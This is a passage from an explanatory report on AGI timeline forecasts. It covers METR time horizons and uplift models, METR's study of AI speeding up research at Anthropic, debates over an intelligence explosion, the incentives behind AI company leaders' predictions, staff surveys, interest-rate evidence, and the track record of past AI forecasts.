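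*METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January data, calculated that horizons were growing tenfold a year. It attributed the pace to a shift of computing power into reinforcement learning, the training method that rewards correct answers, and expected slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once that shift was complete. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not come by November.

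### AI that speeds up AI research

Forecasters who extend a straight line on the METR graph assume that AI research will proceed much as before. The AI Futures Project built its model to avoid that assumption. AI that writes code helps researchers run more experiments, and AI with good "research taste" (judgement about which experiments are worth running) helps them choose better ones. Both lead to better algorithms, which produce better AI. In the model, this loop begins when AI automates coding, continues when it automates research taste, and may end in an intelligence explosion, a period when AI improves itself very quickly.

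The model first used METR's horizons to forecast when coding would be fully automated. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues gave most weight instead to uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. They made the change because they did not know which horizon would correspond to Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. They assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median values were an uplift of 2 at the time, an uplift of 20 at Automated Coder, and a doubling time of 5 months. Uplift minus 1 then has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts Automated Coder in May 2028.

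Even with a clearer target, the forecast remains uncertain because nobody knows today's uplift well. An experiment by METR found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In an internal survey at Anthropic in April, the typical answer was 4. With Kokotajlo's other values, the forecast is spring 2030 if today's uplift is 1.04 and autumn 2027 if it is 4.

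Kokotajlo was struck that estimates based on uplift, company revenue and time horizons all gave him basically the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the values for all three. The group acknowledged that it might have been biased towards confirming its existing views, though it tried not to look at the results while choosing the values.

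In November the group changed its dates after METR's study of Anthropic, for which METR spent 11 weeks looking at internal data and interviewing staff. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, gives the main figures. A combined score on many tests had risen by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and by about 29 a year since, which is 1.9 times as fast (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed. The extra speed is 0.9 times the old rate, and 80% of that is 0.72, so AI's contribution was a speed-up of about 1.7, which surprised Lifland and colleagues. When METR tried other ways of estimating the tests' difficulty, the total speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. With the same 80% share, AI's contribution would range from 1.1, which is barely noticeable, to 2.5.

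Outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also acknowledged that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

From the study and from Anthropic's own figures, the AI Futures Project derived several dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher.

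| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the extra uplift from each point of improvement on tests | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff's own estimates of uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Run the full model, keeping only the runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

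Most of these methods rely on data from a single company over about a year, so their agreement does not replace independent evidence. The full model also gives later dates if its runs have to match an estimated speed-up of 1.2 in May. The group published quickly and said its analysis of why its August model failed was highly preliminary. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) drew a similar conclusion from the same study. She wrote that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

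Whether AI progress compounds depends on whether research output grows faster than the difficulty of further improvements. Suppose software becomes twice as efficient, so a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The next doubling is harder because researchers have already found the easy ideas. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, twice the workforce finishes it in 75% of the time. If the first doubling took 12 months, the next would take 9, then 6.75, and any number of doublings would finish within 48 months. If each doubling instead takes 2.5 times as much work, it takes 25% longer than the last and progress slows. Progress can also slow if the researchers have to wait for computing power. If twice the workforce produces only 1.4 times the output, even doublings that need 1.5 times as much work each take about 7% longer than the last.

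After METR's study, Davidson reassessed each link in the loop. He became much more confident that better AI adds a lot of research labour, but changed his mind only slightly on whether more labour leads to more progress when computing power stays fixed. A doubling of speed without an obvious bottleneck contradicts economists who thought shortages of computing power would slow progress early, but shortages could still slow it later. He also thinks some improvements may work only in very large training runs, so AI researchers limited to small experiments would never find them. He considers an intelligence explosion more likely than before but far from inevitable.

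Forecasters had disagreed about the loop even before this evidence. In a 2025 pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how likely it was that AI progress would triple in speed for two years before 2029. The median expert said 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. When the organisers asked them to suppose that AI did better than people at open-ended research projects lasting a month, the answers were 20.5% and 18%. This supposition closed most of the gap, which weakly suggests, given the small sample, that the superforecasters' main doubt was about how capable AI would become.

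### Electricity as the comparison

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, used electricity and the internet as their reference class in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) and expected AI's effects to take decades. They separate the invention of a method, the building of useful products from it, and adoption by people and organisations, which they see as the slowest part.

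Their main example is the American factory. Owners first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power around the building, so they gained little. Productivity rose only after engineers gave each machine its own motor and laid out new buildings around the flow of work. That took decades because it required new factories, and managers and workers who knew how to use them. On this view, a hospital that buys a brilliant AI will likewise have to change its procedures, satisfy regulators and learn when to trust the system.

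This argument is about when AI will affect the economy, and on its own it does not imply that AGI will arrive later. Narayanan and Kapoor connect the two by arguing that AI will have to learn many skills from real use in organisations. If they are right, slow adoption would also slow AI progress.

The evidence on adoption is mixed. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week and that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did, although adoption probably remains below 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that user counts are a poor measure of how much people rely on a tool. They cite a 2024 American survey that found 40% of adults had used generative AI, but that it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Tests on ordinary work also show a gap between benchmark scores and usefulness.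 Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's staff, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

One reply is that AI research needs very little outside adoption. The companies that build AI are also its first users, and they can change their procedures in weeks. Slow adoption by hospitals would not delay an AI that designs better AI inside the company that made it. Electricity is no precedent for this, because motors did not design better motors. Another reply is that an AI able to do any job could also reorganise the factory, a task earlier technologies left to people. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) lists such a rapid transformation among the views common in AI safety circles, where some expect a century of technological progress within a decade.

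In a June 2025 debate with Kokotajlo on the Limitless Podcast, Narayanan maintained that AI would be powerful but slow to reshape society. The Automated Coder and Superhuman AI Researcher milestones need to be reached only inside one company, so the comparison with electricity matters for them only if AI can't become a great programmer or researcher without first learning from the outside world.

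### What separates 2027 from 2040

Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, compared their forecasts in November 2026, in a conversation that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027. Erdil's median for full automation was 2040. Full automation includes much more than research, so the 13-year gap overstates their disagreement.

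Both men thought they disagreed mainly about the "software-only singularity", the idea that AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips and roughly fixed real-world data could improve algorithms so fast that ten years of progress would fit into about six months. Erdil gave it a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years because he thought the evidence didn't support more. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. He also expected today's weaknesses, such as needing huge amounts of data to learn something new, to disappear relatively quickly once AI did the research.

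Patel reports that they agreed the difference in probability was not huge, but a modest difference can move a median by many years. Suppose the loop, if it works, brings full automation by 2029. A forecaster who gives the loop a 15% chance and has a median of 2040 must think full automation has a 41% chance of arriving by 2040 if the loop fails, since 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.41 = 0.5. If she raised her probability for the loop to 45% and kept her other views, her median would move to the year by which she puts the chance of full automation without the loop at 9%. At 55%, her median would fall before 2030.

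Erdil's forecasts have changed too. In the 2025 interview *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, he and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu gave timelines of 2045 or later and did not think an intelligence explosion was plausible. He now expects that by the end of 2027 AI will beat any computer game sold on the online store Steam and will control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. He and Kokotajlo therefore disagree much less about the next year of ordinary progress than about whether that progress will start to speed itself up.

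Measuring how much computing power AI researchers need and how much each new model speeds up development of the next could help settle that question. AI companies hold these data internally, as Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) points out.

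## Incentives and selection in public predictions

The heads of AI companies have internal data that outside forecasters lack, and they benefit when investors, recruits and governments expect AGI soon. Their predicted dates are among the earliest, and how much weight those predictions deserve depends on why they are so early.

### What the leaders said

The table lists well-known statements by Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI.

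| When | Who | Milestone | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Musk | AI smarter than any single human | End of 2025 |
| December 2024 | Musk | AI smarter than all humans combined | 2030, "100%" |
| January 2025 | Amodei | AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" | 2026 or 2027 |
| January 2025 | Altman | AGI | "Probably" before January 2029 |
| October 2025 | Altman | "A true automated AI researcher" | March 2028 |
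| February 2026 | Altman | More of the world's "intellectual capacity" inside data centres than outside | End of 2028 |
| February 2026 | Hassabis | AGI, which he usually defines as AI with all human cognitive abilities | 2031 to 2034 |

The statements up to January 2025 appear in Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. Altman gave the March 2028 date in a livestream, where, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, he also called AGI a "hugely overloaded" term. That date is a goal, and a company can set a goal for reasons other than thinking it will probably be met. OpenAI had also set a goal of building an "intern-level" AI researcher by September 2026, and that month it announced that it had succeeded. Because OpenAI both chose the goal and judged the result, the success is weak evidence about its forecasting. The claim about data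 centres, which Outlook Business reported from a summit in India, is even harder to check because there is no unit for intellectual capacity.

### Four explanations and what each predicts

| Explanation | What we should see if it is the main one |
|---|---|
| Motive: early dates bring in money, staff or political influence | Dates follow the speaker's interests, and become later once the speaker has nothing to gain |
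| Selection: people who expect AGI soon go to work at AI companies | People held early dates before they joined, and keep them after they leave |
| Information: insiders know more | Outsiders move towards the insiders' dates when they see the same data |
| Media selection: journalists prefer striking dates | A speaker's full statements are more cautious than the quotes that circulate |

Media selection is the easiest to check. Musk wrote that it was "increasingly likely" that AI would surpass any single human by the end of 2025, and Gizmodo reported the prediction without that qualification. Amodei wrote in October 2024 that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer, and he included a similar caveat in a January 2026 essay. Coverage can also oversimplify sceptics' views. Gizmodo described Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, as "famously a non-believer" in November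 2025, the same month he announced a Microsoft team to build superintelligence.

The leaders sound less certain once their qualifications are restored, but their dates are still early. Amodei's cautious version still treats one or two years as a real possibility. Any list of famous statements, including the one above, probably leans early, because journalists choose whom to quote and an executive who expects AGI in 2045 is less newsworthy.

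### Testing the motive

A startup founder interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) described a financial motive, saying that AI companies have to raise another $20 billion every year, which means managing investors' expectations.

The timing of some statements fits the idea that incentives shape public predictions. Altman announced the March 2028 goal on the day OpenAI changed its corporate structure, as Storyboard18's *OpenAI aims to build a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028* (2025) noted. In India, he predicted early superintelligence within a couple of years and called for a global body to coordinate AI governance, which he compared to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years*. But OpenAI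 has spent most of the past few years raising money, restructuring or lobbying, so almost any statement by Altman would have coincided with one of these.

Altman has lowered expectations as well as raised them. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI", a claim TIME quoted alongside the company's definition of AGI. Later that month, when rumours spread that OpenAI had already built it, he told fans to cut their expectations a hundredfold (Fortune, 2025). Someone who only wanted to create excitement would have left the rumours alone, though a company also has reason to avoid disappointing customers just before a product launch. If incentives can explain both raising and lowering expectations, single statements can't test that explanation.

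Comparing leaders is a slightly better test. Hassabis gives the latest dates of the four, and Google can fund his research from its profits, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have needed outside investors. This fits the motive explanation. However, Meta also funds its AI from profits, and Mark Zuckerberg says superintelligence is "in sight". Marc Benioff, whose company Salesforce sells AI products, called the excitement about AGI a form of "hypnosis". Six executives are too few to settle whether motives explain the differences.

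### People who left and people with no stake

Daniel Kokotajlo has given some of the earliest AGI dates of any forecaster since he left OpenAI in 2024. He is the clearest counterexample to the view that motive is the main cause of early dates, which implies that people would give later dates after leaving an AI company. He had published a scenario of fast AI progress in 2021, before he joined OpenAI. When he left, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition.

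Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 and estimated, without much confidence, that AI would become more intelligent than people in 5 to 20 years. Yoshua Bengio, an academic, gave the same range that year. Both have since signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until certain conditions are met, so promoting the industry is an unlikely motive for their estimates. But people who have left AI companies don't all agree. Andrej Karpathy, who left OpenAI in 2024, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away.

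Field and colleagues interviewed four former researchers from leading AI companies, who had mixed views on whether the path to automating AI research was clear. We would expect this mix if some people leave because they no longer share their colleagues' outlook, so former employees' views aren't reliable evidence of what someone would believe without a stake in the company.

These people all face other pressures too. Kokotajlo now runs an organisation known for its early dates, and he would lose much of his reputation if he were badly wrong. Still, people clearly don't need a financial motive to predict an early date. In 2023, Samotsvety, a group of highly successful forecasters, gave AGI about a 28% chance of arriving by 2030. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, adds that the group's members were probably selected for thinking AI important.

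Some people thought transformative AI might be near before they founded or joined an AI company, which also points to selection. Anthropic says its founders started the company because they thought AI might have an effect comparable to the industrial revolution, "perhaps in the coming decade". A company's account of its own founding is not independent evidence, but individual careers follow the same pattern. In Carlsmith (2025), *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Joe Carlsmith describes working from 2019 on a research team whose hypotheses someone summarised as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". He joined Anthropic in November 2025. Field and colleagues' interviewees at AI companies also described "deep believers" moving from universities into the companies.

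### What Anthropic's staff expect

Employees are a better test than chief executives, because there are many of them and no single employee's answer to an internal poll attracts investors. In August 2026 Anthropic asked 1,334 of its staff and 10,980 American adults mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff and 39% of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

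The two surveys differed in ways that affect the comparison. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the report, explains that the public sample came from an online panel weighted to match the population, while the staff answers were unweighted. The analysis also left out members of the public who chose "don't know", who made up 12% to 21% of the sample depending on the question. Counting them as not expecting a discovery would lower the public's 39% to between 31% and 34%. The public figure is also somewhat unstable, since it rose to 44% when the pollster repeated the question in September.

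Both groups had similar views of what AI could already do, which counts against the idea that staff expect more because they have seen better systems than everyone else. Staff may still have better information about how fast AI is improving. One researcher who had left a leading AI company told Field and colleagues that much of the difference comes from watching how fast things have gone and remembering which objections "just turned out to be false".

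Staff also get more out of the same technology. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff said that a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26% of American adults. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August the company's interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. Someone who works alongside that many agents will find it easier to imagine AI doing most of their job. More than half of the staff thought that by 2030 AI could handle at least four fifths of what they do now, compared with 5% of American workers.

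Sacher and colleagues also put each person's answers into an economic model, which implied American economic growth in 2030 of 5.4% for the median member of the public and 17.1% for the median staff member. Beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to this gap. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, to about the same degree.

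The motive explanation fits these answers poorly, because few people would make up a prediction that AI will take over most of their own job. But staff own shares, and wishful thinking can influence their predictions without any intention to mislead. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes true believers at the company now working alongside people who hoped to profit from its stock market listing.

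The staff's answers aren't independent of one another either. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) summarises a *Washington Post* report that Amodei leads his workforce through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks. If those talks shape what staff expect, 1,334 similar answers are much weaker evidence than 1,334 separate judgements. A better design would survey people in their first week and again a year later. Early AGI dates in the first survey would point to selection, while dates that moved after people joined would point to new information or the influence of colleagues.

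The best evidence for the information explanation comes from outsiders who saw inside the companies. Anthropic claims that its research institute has information available only to builders of frontier AI. When METR's staff examined some of that information in the autumn, independent forecasters such as Lifland and Davidson, who had no shares at stake, moved towards the companies' view. But they were already sympathetic to short timelines, so a more sceptical reader's response to the same study would be a stronger test.

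### Pressures towards later dates

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies and nine in universities. The company researchers mostly saw a clear path to AI that automates AI research, while the academics were more divided and several saw major obstacles. The sample was small and not random. Many participants had published on self-improving AI or attended workshops on related topics, and others came through personal networks. Academics with no interest in the subject were therefore unlikely to take part, so the gap between company researchers and academics may be wider across the whole field.

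Academics also described social pressures. One said that people who raise the idea of an intelligence explosion risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A company researcher thought that academics could lose funding for such talk. A professor called scepticism a cultural habit in academia, where "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". Academics remember decades of failed promises about AI, which add to the social pressure but are also a reason for doubt.

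Fear of ridicule doesn't seem to be the main reason academics give later dates. If it were, they would give earlier ones when nobody could identify them. The AI Impacts surveys come close to testing this because they publish only combined results, and researchers' 2023 date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was still 2047. However, researchers may come to believe what is comfortable to say.

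Sceptics can also have a stake in their predictions. Yann LeCun, who has long argued that large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, left Meta to start a company based on a different approach. Like Amodei, he held his view well before starting his company, so his case also looks more like selection than motive. Narayanan and Kapoor published a book called *AI Snake Oil* in 2024, and a well-known position is harder for an author to abandon, which applies equally to Kokotajlo.

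Some wrong predictions are also exposed sooner than others. A forecaster who says 2027 will face mockery in 2028 if AGI hasn't arrived, whereas one who says 2070 will probably have retired before anyone can check. Cautious forecasters who care mainly about their reputation will therefore lean late, while those who want attention will lean early. Neither incentive is evidence about which date is right, and discounting only company leaders' forecasts for their interests would bias the overall estimate towards later dates.

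### Ninety percent of the code

Amodei made an unusually checkable prediction at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025. He said AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He added that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the main design decisions.

The deadline for 90% was September 2025, and "the code" has several possible meanings.

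| Reading | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of all code everywhere | September 2025 | False |
| 90% on many teams at Anthropic | September 2025 | True or nearly true, by Amodei's account |
| 90% across the whole of Anthropic | September 2025 | True by September 2026 |
| Essentially all code everywhere | March 2026 | False |

Amodei's prediction clearly failed as a claim about code worldwide. In October 2025 Google's chief executive said AI wrote nearly half of the company's new code, and most companies use AI far less than Google does. The same month, Amodei defended the prediction by saying it had come true within Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with, though he conceded that it was true on many teams but not uniformly.

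Anthropic stated in its October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. A false statement in such a filing can bring legal penalties, unlike a remark on stage. *How AI Is Reshaping Work* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026), a newsletter summary of Anthropic's own research, gives a figure of over 80% for code merged into the company's repository. The two figures may cover different periods or count different things. On the stricter reading, Amodei's prediction came true up to a year late at his own company, which he knew best, and was much further off for everyone else.

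Most of his listeners would have taken "the code" to mean code in general, and by that standard he was wrong. He seems to have had good information about what AI could do but assumed that other companies would adopt it as fast as his own. If other leaders make the same mistake, their dates for changes inside their own companies deserve more trust than those for the economy.

AI's share of code is also a poor measure of how much of a programmer's job it has taken over. Suppose people and AI each write 50 of a company's 100 changes a week. If the total grows fivefold and people still write 50, AI's share rises to 90%. Anthropic's code volume did grow about fivefold in half a year. According to CTB with Zhou Zhou, Anthropic's agents also spend 80% of their time waiting for people to reply. Claude can therefore write 90% of the code while the company remains far from the Automated Coder milestone,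 which requires that it would rather lose its engineers than its AI.

### Forecasts backed by money

Investors lose money when they are wrong, so market prices might reflect sincere forecasts better than speeches do. In January 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise if investors expect transformative AI. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon or expect AI to kill everyone, so borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract savings.

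Economists usually write the link as

r = ρ + γg,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth of consumption and γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to someone who is getting richer. A yearly risk of extinction adds to r in the same way as impatience. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1 and growth at 2%, the rate is 3%.

If investors think there is a 50% chance that growth will jump to 30% a year in five years, a ten-year bond in this model would have to pay about 7.7% a year. In January 2023, inflation-protected ten-year US bonds paid about 1.5%, and Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within 30 years.

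The argument is much stronger against confident forecasts than against cautious ones. If investors give the jump a 10% chance, the rate in the example rises only from 3% to 3.8%, and inflation policy or government borrowing can easily move rates that far. Low rates therefore count against the view that most investors expect explosive growth soon, but they are compatible with a serious chance of it, such as 10%.

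The formula also has terms for growth and extinction, but none for AGI. Economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected growth of only about 3.5% even after rapid AI progress. Investors who agreed could be certain of AGI by 2030 and still barely change bond prices. Investors who feared losing their jobs to AI might save more, which would push interest rates down.

Evidence suggests that bonds react to AI news in the opposite way from what the theory's simplest version predicts. The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied American bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024 and found that long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. Investors may have lowered their estimates of extreme outcomes, or they may have been reacting to something the theory leaves out. Economists disagree about whether good news about AI should raise or lower bond prices,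 so it is hard to infer an AGI date from them.

Share prices are no easier to interpret. Anthropic sold its first public shares on 19 November 2026 at $83 each, and by the end of the day the market valued the company at about $1.75 trillion. The shares fell below $83 within a week and stood about 45% above it by 4 December, but nobody's estimate of when AGI will arrive changed that much in those two weeks.

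A company's value depends on its future profits, and AGI could arrive without making its builders rich if competition drove prices down or a government took control. A company could also justify a trillion-dollar valuation by selling very good software for decades without building AGI. Sarma and colleagues still regard investment in AI as an informed bet by people with money at risk. They also warn that people with stakes in AI companies may have reason to distort prediction markets on AGI, especially markets on distant dates, where few people trade and a wealthy participant can move the price.

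## How past AI forecasts turned out

Since the 1950s, people have predicted when human-level AI would arrive, and enough of those dates have passed to compare the forecasts with events. The famous early predictions were decades too early. Since 2021, most checkable forecasts of AI test scores have underestimated how quickly the scores would rise.

### Deadlines set between 1958 and 1988

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing "any work a man can do". Marvin Minsky, co-founder of the AI laboratory at MIT, predicted in 1967 that researchers would substantially solve the problem of creating AI within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years, though he later said the magazine had misquoted him. The website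 Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists several more such forecasts.

| Made in | Who | Prediction | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Herbert Simon and Allen Newell | A computer will be world chess champion | 1968 |
| 1965 | Simon | Machines can do any human work | 1985 |
| 1965 | I. J. Good | "More probable than not" that someone builds an ultraintelligent machine | 2000 |
| 1967 | Minsky | The problem of creating AI is substantially solved | About 1997 |
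| 1970 | Minsky (disputed) | A machine has average human general intelligence | 1973 to 1978 |
| 1988 | Hans Moravec | Computers have humanlike abilities | About 2010 |

Only the chess prediction has clearly come true, 29 years late, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. Researchers in the 1960s had programs that proved theorems and played simple games, and they assumed the same methods would work for everything else.

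These quotations can't show how common the mistake was, because the website lists only predictions that failed or are still open. Bold predictions are also easier to remember than cautious ones. In the early 1970s the British researcher Donald Michie surveyed 67 computer scientists working in or near the field, and most thought human-level AI was at least 20 years away.

### Ninety-five dated predictions

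Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's 2012 paper *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* used a database of 257 public statements about AI's future, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Over a third of those dates fell 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Experts and non-experts made similar predictions, and both resembled the predictions that had already failed.

Forecasts that put AGI about 20 years away, no matter when people make them, suggest that the dates don't come from evidence about AI. Twenty years is soon enough to interest an audience and far enough off that few people will remember to check the forecast.

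In 2016 AI Impacts reported that the comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The database had no column for whether someone was an expert, and Armstrong and Sotala had misread one that recorded how the person arrived at the prediction, for example by relying on an expert's authority. When AI Impacts sorted the people by occupation, researchers working specifically on general AI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers did.

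The clustering at 15 to 25 years doesn't depend on that column, but it comes from people who chose to make public predictions, and AI Impacts found that they gave earlier dates than similar people did in surveys. Two of today's best-known medians, 2047 from the 2023 researcher survey and 2050 from the LEAP experts, do fall in that window, as each was 24 years away when respondents gave it. But researchers surveyed in 2016 put the same milestone 45 years away, and the AI Futures Project now expects its milestones within a year or two, so forecasters don't always answer "about 20 years".

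### Forecasts of test scores since 2021

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, paid forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict AI's scores on two tests: MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Their median forecast for MATH in June 2022 was about 13%, but the best AI scored about 50%. According to Sarma and colleagues, results like this fell in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions", so the forecasters had underestimated both the score and their own uncertainty.

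Steinhardt also compared groups of forecasters and found that he and the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated, while Hypermind's superforecasters had guessed furthest below the actual scores. A year later the machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, but the superforecasters were still guessing too low. Expertise didn't always help, though. In 2021 Alexander Wei, one of Steinhardt's doctoral students, predicted that AI would score 30% on MATH by July 2025, and thought everyone else was too optimistic. In July 2025 he announced that an OpenAI model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (*OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, 2025).

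The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) asked similar questions in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had an answer by mid-2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to the AI results that later occurred.

| What AI achieved | Experts | Superforecasters |
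|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The superforecasters' median date for the olympiad gold was 2035, ten years too late, and the experts' was 2030, five years too late. The two groups did about equally well across all 38 questions, which also covered subjects such as renewable energy and bioweapons. The experts' advantage was therefore specific to AI, and the superforecasters must have done better on other subjects.

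The experts gave each of these four outcomes between 2.2 and 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. The same improvement in language models produced all four results, so they are not independent tests. The evidence in the experts' favour is therefore probably much closer to 3 to 1 than to the figure of about 65 to 1 we would get by multiplying the four ratios.

The olympiad also settled a bet between Eliezer Yudkowsky and AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts the result as a hit for Yudkowsky. He had put the chance of gold by 2025 at 16% or more and Christiano at 8%, so both thought it unlikely. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, would be about 0.71 and 0.85, while a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25.

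Not every forecast was too slow. In a 2016 survey, AI researchers predicted when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the survey, noted that many of the predicted dates fell within ten years, so checking them would show how reliable individual experts were. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the 32 forecasts with what AI could do in 2023 and judged the researchers "just right" overall. By then AI could write high-school essays, which surprised much of the press, but it still could not fold laundry or win at Angry Birds. Forecasts from the survey's 2022 wave look worse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that researchers expected AI to need years before it could write a history essay or answer easily searchable questions better than an expert, and ChatGPT came out a few months later.

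In a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, in the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, in economic indicators, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy. People who expected AI to improve through growth in resources alone were partly wrong about the cause, and still underestimated how much it would improve.

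### A one-year survey with every answer in

The most complete check on short-range forecasts comes from a survey by AI Digest, a group that publishes explanations of AI. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025 (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results.

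| Measure | When they answered | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's reference solution) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
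| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Forecasters were almost exactly right on two of the five tests. Their 40% forecast for FrontierMath makes them look slightly more accurate than they were, because OpenAI announced its o3 model in the middle of the survey with a reported score of 24%. The median forecast from people who answered before the announcement was below 24%, so AI beat their forecast for the end of 2025 a year early.

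Survey respondents underestimated the AI companies' combined revenue by almost half, partly because the survey's starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By the end of that year, the companies' combined revenue rate was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have brought it to at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting point. It actually grew about 4.8 times.

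Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Epoch AI judged that all three happened. On that judgement, the median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time. But OpenAI replaced its rating system in April 2025, and the organisers at first expected to leave the weapons question unresolved. Without that question the score is 0.14, so a score based on only three questions is weak evidence of how well the respondents forecast.

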